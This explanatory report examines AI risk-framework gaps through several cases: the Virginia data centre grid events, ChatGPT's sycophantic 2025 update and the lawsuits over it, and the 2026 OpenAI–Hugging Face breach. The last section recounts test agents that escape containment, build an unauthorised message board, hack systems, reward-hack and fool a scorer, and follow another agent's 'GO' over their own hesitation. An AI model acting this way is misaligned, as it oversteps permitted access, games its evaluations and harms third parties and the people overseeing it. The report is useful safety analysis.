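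National oversight has grown too. The government opened a public register of algorithms in December 2022, and in January 2023 the data protection authority set up a department to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. The regulator has watched the tax authority more closely since mid-2024, as it noted in *BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). According to *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2025), the regulator asked the tax authority in August 2025 for a plan to check its selection tools against Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means.

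These measures make it more likely that someone will notice a biased selection model, but they do less about what happens after selection. Dienst Toeslagen's safeguards require a person to assess every claim a model selects, but caseworkers already did this throughout the scandal.

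## Data centres and the power grid

AI can also cause harm through the data centres it runs in. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously, removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The area, nicknamed Data Center Alley, has more than 200 data centres and uses about as much electricity as Boston, according to *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald.

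AI was only part of what these data centres ran. Data centres also host websites, video streaming and ordinary business software, and nobody has published AI's share of the demand that disappeared that evening. The event matters here because AI is now the main reason for building larger data centres.

### Six faults in 82 seconds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, reconstructed the event in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025. At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches cut off the line within a twentieth of a second.

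Many short circuits are brief, for instance when a branch touches a line, so the switches then reconnect the line in case the fault has cleared. This line's controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end. The first attempts at the two ends coincided and the other four came separately, so the permanent fault recurred five times. Including the original fault, the line had six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds. Each fault reduced voltage in the area to between 25% and 40% of normal.

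Data centres protect their computers from such dips with an uninterruptible power supply, usually batteries that take over instantly and switch back to the grid when the voltage recovers. Some of the Virginia sites also had a control that counted the dips. Typically, if this control detects three within a minute, it moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

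The data centres' own controls, rather than utility equipment, disconnected them, as their owners intended. Retrying a failed line is also normal practice, and NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between the retries and the controls. This is an interaction gap, because an engineer who checked either scheme alone could reasonably have approved it.

### Why losing demand endangers a grid

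Power plants must generate almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at each moment. When demand suddenly drops, the surplus energy speeds up the generators and raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because less power flows through the lines. If either goes too high, protective equipment can disconnect power plants, which may turn the surplus into a shortage and then cause a blackout.

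In July 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to return to normal. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supports voltage. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, also worked with the local utility, Dominion Energy, to reduce output from power plants. Reuters described the event as a near miss, while NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level. But NERC warned that grid operators had planned for the sudden loss of large power plants, not of this much demand.

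In March 2026, PJ Media's *Another AI Nightmare for Electrical Grid Operators* quoted a PJM executive, Mike Bryson, who worried about losing 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts of demand at once. A larger loss than the previous one followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts dropped off PJM's grid, nearly 4% of its total demand. PJM reported that a mechanical failure had put another 230-kilovolt line out of service. About 2,970 megawatts of data centre demand dropped off first, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage then caused a second group of data centres to drop off. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, less than the 30 that NERC's standards allow.

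The data centres disconnected from the grid together because they had similar protection. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon, explains in the POWER Magazine commentary *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies copied the same designs from campus to campus. Each setting made sense when data centres were too small to noticeably affect the grid, since switching to batteries costs almost nothing and a computer failure can be very expensive. But the copying meant that thousands of near-identical devices reacted to the same dip.

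### What AI adds

The first difference is size. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that AI training campuses now range from 300 to 10,000 megawatts, and that some 2,000-megawatt sites are already partly operating. One 2,000-megawatt site could remove more demand from the grid than about 60 data centres did in 2024.

Training also makes power use swing rapidly. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that a widely used AI chip cuts its power use by 80% almost instantly during these pauses, and gives an example in which demand falls from 35 megawatts to 7. If a 2,000-megawatt campus used all its power for one training run with proportional swings, demand would drop by 1,600 megawatts at each pause, without any fault on the grid. Real swings would probably be smaller, because cooling systems keep running and operators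 can smooth the demand. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that spreads each change over tens of seconds.

The rhythm of the swings matters as well as their size. Measurements cited in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) show that they repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. A power grid also has natural rhythms, in which generators in different regions speed up and slow down slightly against each other. If the swings from training match one of these rhythms, repeated small swings could build up into a large oscillation. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models how this could spread over a wide area.

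The Virginia events began with faults on power lines, not with training swings. Evidence that the swings are dangerous comes more from modelling, although NERC says it has also observed significant oscillations from large customers. A NERC white paper rated the swings a "high likelihood, high impact" risk, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. Sudden disconnection, by contrast, is well documented and not specific to AI. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator recorded 26 cases between January 2023 and September 2025 in which cryptocurrency sites dropped more than 100 megawatts after a disturbance.

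### Alerts and new rules

NERC set up a task force on large electricity users in August 2024, a month after the first Virginia event. In September 2025 it sent utilities and grid operators an alert with recommended practices. Their replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres, so on 4 May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. It was the third alert NERC had issued at that level, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*.

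The May alert lists seven "essential actions", including finding out exactly when a data centre's equipment will disconnect, testing new sites under changing voltage, and installing recorders to capture what happens during a fault. Utilities and grid operators had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to act. NERC did not send the alert to data centre owners, because it did not yet regulate them.

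Binding rules have followed slowly:

| Measure | Status | Would it stop data centres leaving too early? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas rule | In force since 1 August 2026 | Yes, in Texas |
| PJM's proposed rule | Drafted in September 2026 | Yes, in PJM's area, with separate treatment for sites already being planned |
| NERC's first standards | Due with the federal regulator by 31 December 2026 | No, they set no minimum for how large a dip a site must tolerate |
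| NERC's later standards | Expected in 2027 | Yes |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered the first standards on 16 July 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event. It said voluntary timelines did not provide enough certainty. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

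NERC's standards may leave out many smaller sites. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the October version would apply to data centres of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. In July 2024, 60 data centres dropped a total of about 1,500 megawatts, an average of 25 megawatts each. If regulators count each of those sites separately, many could fall below the limit, although together they caused the event. Regulators could narrow this threshold gap by combining the loads of buildings that share a connection, or by choosing a lower limit, such as the 20 megawatts in NERC's draft registration criteria for data centres.

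### Electricity bills and ballot measures

The growth of data centres also affects people who live far from them. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and customers ultimately cover the cost. The last two auctions failed to secure enough supply. POWER Magazine reports that the most recent, which ended in July 2026, fell about 6,800 megawatts short even at the maximum price of $325 per megawatt per day. PJM expects peak demand to rise by about 32,000 megawatts between 2024 and 2030, and attributes roughly 30,000 of that to data centres. Supply is also tight because plants totalling about 15,000 megawatts have closed in PJM's area since 2022.

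To change who bears the risk, PJM now wants to stop buying supply for new large customers that bring none of their own, starting with the auction for 2029/2030, according to the American Public Power Association. Developers would then have a strong reason to finance power plants as well as data centres, which would make each project more expensive and expose its lenders to the energy market. A data centre earns nothing if it cannot get a connection, and *EasyRider* notes that some projects have already failed to win approval because of the instability that training can cause.

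Local voters are another obstacle. On 3 November 2026, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures concerning data centres. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that all but one went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned data centres outright. Some of the measures elsewhere were only advisory.

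About 77% of voters opposed data centre development, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). This is weak evidence about the country as a whole, because citizens had started more than half of the measures they voted on, presumably where opposition was already strong. In a more informative poll in October, 71% of people in Ohio supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

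Voters' concerns included utility bills, water, noise, land and pressure on local grids. Jamil Davis, an organiser in Florida, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on doors. There is no good evidence that the disconnections in Virginia influenced the vote. The rapid growth of data centres contributed to the grid events, the bills and the political opposition, so it was more like a common cause than the first step in a cascade. Savalia warns that the problems could still reinforce each other, because each large disconnection gives opponents another argument against new sites.

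### What the lists contained before July 2024

The MIT repository's first version drew on frameworks that predate the Virginia event. Its closest heading is environmental harm, which would direct attention to how much electricity AI uses and what pollution results. The danger in Virginia came from data centres suddenly using less electricity, so the heading gave grid operators no reason to check backup systems.

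OpenAI's December 2023 framework covered what its models could do. The computers in Virginia would have switched to batteries whether they were training a dangerous model or streaming films, so no one could have predicted the event by testing a model. This scope gap is defensible, because a panel that judges whether a model can help make a biological weapon is poorly suited to setting the voltage at which a data centre disconnects from the grid.

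Grid planners had the relevant expertise and a clear duty to keep the system stable, but their lists also had a gap in scope. NERC's planning standard generally requires that an ordinary fault not cut customers off if protective equipment clears it correctly. The definition behind that rule excludes customers who disconnect themselves. Planners treated data centres as large customers that would keep drawing power unless a utility cut them off. NERC (2026) later told its board that planning studies had not predicted the losses of demand.

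Responsibility was also split between utilities, which controlled the lines, and data centre owners, who controlled the protection settings, and neither had to coordinate with the other. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) found a similar division in research, which often treats computing, power equipment and the grid separately. None of the three kinds of list therefore passes the test, although the grid standards came closest because they had an owner who could correct them.

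### The case for leaving it to grid engineers

Grid engineers found this problem and are handling it, which is a good argument against treating it as a special AI risk. NERC identified the cause within six months, and operators kept both events under control. Engineers had already dealt with a similar problem at wind and solar farms, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of cautious settings. PJM adopted voluntary guidelines for those farms in 2019, and mandatory standards eventually followed. The remedy for data centres is much the same, and it works equally well for cryptocurrency mining sites. Listing "grid instability" in an AI risk register would have added little to that remedy.

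The argument is weaker on timing. NERC's review in January 2025 identified the dangerous settings and recommended that utilities study how much demand could disconnect at once. Eighteen months later, the same weakness caused a loss two and a half times as large. Regulators moved wind and solar farms from voluntary guidance to mandatory rules, but AI companies can add demand much faster than regulators write standards. Grid engineers also have no authority over local bans and only limited influence on electricity prices.

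Planners also need information that only data centre operators have. In its May alert, NERC asks planners to find out whether a site will be used for AI training, and to review it again if, for example, a cryptocurrency mine becomes a training centre. A company could also change the rhythm of its power swings by starting a different training run on the same chips. NERC lists growth, changes to equipment settings and a significantly different use of the site as reasons for a new review, but the list does not clearly include a new training run.

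## ChatGPT's flattery and users' emotional dependence, 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more prone to *sycophancy*, which means flattering users and telling them what they want to hear. The company began withdrawing the update within days. None of its release tests had measured sycophancy. Families and state governments have since sued OpenAI over suicides, delusions and emotional dependence, and their claims extend well beyond those few days.

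### How the update passed its tests

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers to prompts and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores combine several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

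Adding a second signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the score and user ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer does, 7.5 to 6.5.

OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If that assessment is right, the incident was an interaction gap.

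The update then went through several checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus questions about topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers felt it was slightly "off" |
| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

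OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The company weighed the testers' vague unease against the good results and released the update. The programmer Willison (2025) called this the biggest mistake. The choice was understandable, but the user trial was weak evidence because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped distort the training.

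OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

### The lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, filed the first lawsuit of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". The Decoder reported that they also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

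OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Lawler (2025) in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. The company's terms forbid teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the family had quoted the chats selectively and that the full record included "difficult facts" about Raine's mental health and circumstances. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the company's response "disturbing", according to PC Gamer.

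OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. This is evidence that a safeguard existed, but it could also help the family because it suggests that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and the conversations still continued.

Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI finished releasing the flattering update, so the update cannot explain his death. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August, more than three months after OpenAI withdrew the update. His mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His own estate is pursuing a separate suit.

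The lawsuits therefore challenge ChatGPT's wider design. In a petition published with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs blame a combination of sycophancy, humanlike mannerisms, memory of intimate details, prompts to keep talking and constant availability. They argue that these features fostered dependence and could displace human relationships. Five of the eight cases in the petition involve deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

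In February 2026, a judge grouped those eight cases with four others. OpenAI supported the move, while Raine's father and the executor of the estate of Soelberg's mother opposed it. The litigation was still at an early stage in August, when another judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More suits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, said one concerned a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems who died by suicide. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI would find it harder to attribute his death to an earlier illness.

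Eight states also sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. Florida had brought similar claims in June. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The claim that ChatGPT caused these deaths remains an allegation.

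### Whether chatbots make people ill

Someone who is becoming psychotic or suicidal may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness. So a record of long, disturbing conversations doesn't show whether the illness or the conversations came first, or whether each made the other worse.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that a support group had collected from affected people and those close to them. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described deaths by suicide. About a third of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and in 45% the writer suspected a new mental illness.

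In the reports that gave a date, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April OpenAI released the sycophantic update and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations, but they say the pattern may simply reflect growing use of chatbots. The support group began collecting reports in August 2025, which may also have favoured recent cases. People volunteered these reports, and nobody verified them. The researchers present the results as an early warning, not as evidence of how common the harm is or what causes it.

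*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, also concludes that existing case reports suggest ways in which sycophantic replies might reinforce delusions, but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors describe a chatbot that supported a patient's delusions. They considered this one of several interacting factors in the psychosis, but not the primary cause.

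Studies of ordinary users have produced mixed results. A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, published in March 2025, found that people who used ChatGPT more became lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and linked continued AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.

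That trial is better evidence about cause because it assigned participants randomly, but it was far too small to rule out rare harm. If half the participants used the chatbot and it seriously harmed one user in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one case would be about 9%.

Chatbots have sometimes validated delusions, and OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic model. Such replies plausibly worsen some vulnerable people's condition. It is unknown how often this happens or whether a particular person would have recovered without the chatbot.

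### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious distress or emotional attachment in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and Australian Psychological Society was among those that converted the percentages into numbers of people:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
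|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The first figure is 0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

The estimates are uncertain because OpenAI is trying to detect something rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 shows a sign of crisis, and a detector catches 90% of these users but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 999. The detector would classify nearly everyone correctly, but more than half of its alerts would be false.

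The figures also count people who showed signs of distress or attachment, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have had suicidal thoughts without it, and some may have found help through it. But the figures show how many people a bad reply could affect.

Rare problems are easy to miss in a small test. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Someone who read 1,000 random messages would have about a 61% chance of finding no such signs.

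These harms are also easy to miss in a framework focused on catastrophes, because of a threshold gap. If, hypothetically, ChatGPT's replies led to one additional death for every 20,000 people in a group of 1.2 million, that would be 60 deaths, above the 50-death mark in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. But the deaths would follow different conversations at different times, so they might not meet the framework's single-incident condition.

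The number of people at risk can also grow while the rate stays the same, and a company that tracks only the rate would miss the increase. ChatGPT went from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If a constant 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, their number would rise from 750,000 to 1.35 million.

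### New tests and companion chatbot laws

After the April update, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user ratings were good. In September 2025, it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). It introduced parental controls the same month.

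In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It estimated that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable responses in these areas. On a deliberately difficult test involving signs of psychosis or mania, 92% of the updated model's responses met OpenAI's standards, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5. The earlier score shows that serious weaknesses remained months after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

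OpenAI defined the desired behaviour and calculated these results itself. Outside clinicians also compared responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o gave. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings, so even experts often differ about what a chatbot should say. Other researchers have since developed tests, including *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviour linked to delusions.

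California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If they know a user is a child, they must by default remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. A similar New York law requires reminders for adults too.

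Most of the people in Morrin and colleagues' reports had used a general chatbot, so a law limited to apps sold as companions would leave out many such cases. ChatGPT appeared in 68% of the reports, compared with 8% for Character.AI and under 1% for Replika, two services designed for conversation with artificial characters. SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which could include ChatGPT.

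From July 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will give California a total to monitor, which addresses part of the threshold gap. But a rise could mean that more users are in danger or that a company has become better at detecting them. The law also does not set a number at which the state must act.

### The case for calling it a product fault

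The April update can reasonably count as a failure of product quality. Willison called it a "bug in ChatGPT's personality", and OpenAI filed its longer explanation under "Product". The company found the fault within days, restored an older version and added a test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would have less time for catastrophic risks if it had to review every change in a chatbot's tone. Product liability and consumer protection law already let injured people seek compensation.

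The earlier lists partly support this view. "Overreliance and unsafe use" was already one of the MIT repository's 24 kinds of risk, but the repository didn't make anyone responsible for addressing it. OpenAI's Model Spec came closer because it set rules for how the company's models should behave, including one against sycophancy. It still fails the test used here because no release check enforced that rule. OpenAI had researchers who studied emotional reliance and managers who approved releases, but nobody was required to connect their work, which is an ownership gap.

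OpenAI had removed persuasion from its catastrophe framework earlier the same month, but keeping it might not have helped. Persuasion tests usually measure whether a model can change someone's mind. A sycophantic model agrees with what the person already believes, so it could score poorly on such a test and still be dangerous to someone with delusions.

The product view explains less well how companies would notice the harm. Customers usually complain about a faulty product, but the users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like this one. The flattery became obvious once millions of people had the update. A milder version might have kept its good ratings for months, and people growing dependent on a chatbot are unlikely to report that as a fault.

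A company could deal with this outside its catastrophe framework if its product process had the same power to stop a release. OpenAI promised such a process in May 2025, and its October estimates gave it a way to monitor the number of affected users after release. But it did not say how many would lead it to withdraw a model.

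## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the website where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, because cyberattacks are one of the risk categories it tracks. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call this the first known case in which an AI system chose a target and carried out a whole attack by itself, outside its developer's intentions. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

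### Ten weeks from the first message to the discovery

In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traces the behaviour back to May, when it was training several research models. On 12 May, an agent could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared service that agents used to install software, asking the others for the file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but others found the note and added their own, and the service became an unauthorised message board.

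| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test could continue. |
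| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff opened an incident on 5 July, shut the service down, fixed the weakness and installed a new copy. |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 10–13 July | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke in | Nobody noticed. |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff began stopping the tests. |

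Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

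The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios reported that they also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. The lasting damage appears small, but someone who meant to cause harm could have done far more with the same access.

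### 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

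OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on it for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. Contact with the group seems to have strongly affected whether agents joined, although the agents that found the board may also have been those most inclined to cheat.

Running so many agents also makes rare behaviour likely. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, and a company runs 20,000 of them. The chance that at least one does so is

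1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or about 86%, and one is enough, because the others can then find it. A trial with 300 agents would have only a 3% chance of revealing the problem.

The investigation has important limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July. They estimate their data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the model making mistakes and adopting the attackers' point of view. They did not catch it lying but could not rule that out.

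OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the events of May, the quality of the company's safeguards and its response. Almost everything known about who saw what inside the company therefore comes from OpenAI.

### How a test of hacking became an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each one, a model must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or about 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Comparing each group's share with its size gives

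(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. The estimate may be too high, but models may also have received credit for impossible tasks by cheating, because OpenAI's scoring checked only the answer, not how a model found it.

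Such cheating is called *reward hacking*, or scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Training had encouraged it. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

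OpenAI had also trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both traits help customers with long, difficult jobs. On an impossible task, however, a persistent agent has more time to try forbidden methods, and the message board let each agent build on what the others had found.

OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could generate the expected answer to any task, but they had read that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

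Agents also adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside the test. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and carried on. A few agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that agents tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

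To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. It also ran the test without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain its public products, and its monitors for models' written reasoning did not cover these tests. OpenAI later found that its public product's instructions and software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during the test.

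The harm came from a test for a tracked danger. To find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, OpenAI had to run its strongest models for a long time with few restraints, which made the test dangerous. Safety depended more on the test's containment as the models became stronger, but OpenAI had designed that containment for weaker models.

The incident arose from a combination of the test, the training and the shared service. This makes it an interaction gap, since an assessor could have approved each one separately. OpenAI calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but "rare" is hard to accept because agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and they built a new board the day after the tests resumed.

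### Three sightings and no owner

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. In late May, they saw agents contacting one another and using the internet, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. This raised a question of *alignment*, which is whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend.

The staff who handled the July outage had a failed service and evidence that someone had gained administrator access to it. They revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness, reported it to the software's maker and installed a new copy. These steps were sensible for a security team, but they also happened to erase the message board. The people leading the response did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant.

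Someone who saw only the outage could reasonably conclude that the weakness was the cause and that fixing it had solved the problem. If they had also known what had happened in May, they would have had reason to expect the agents to look for another way out, and might have kept the tests paused until OpenAI understood the behaviour.

As a result, nobody at OpenAI was clearly responsible for deciding whether the agents' behaviour made it unsafe to continue, although researchers ran the tests and security staff protected the company's systems. Control-structure analysis, which maps who directs and informs whom, is meant to find such gaps in responsibility.

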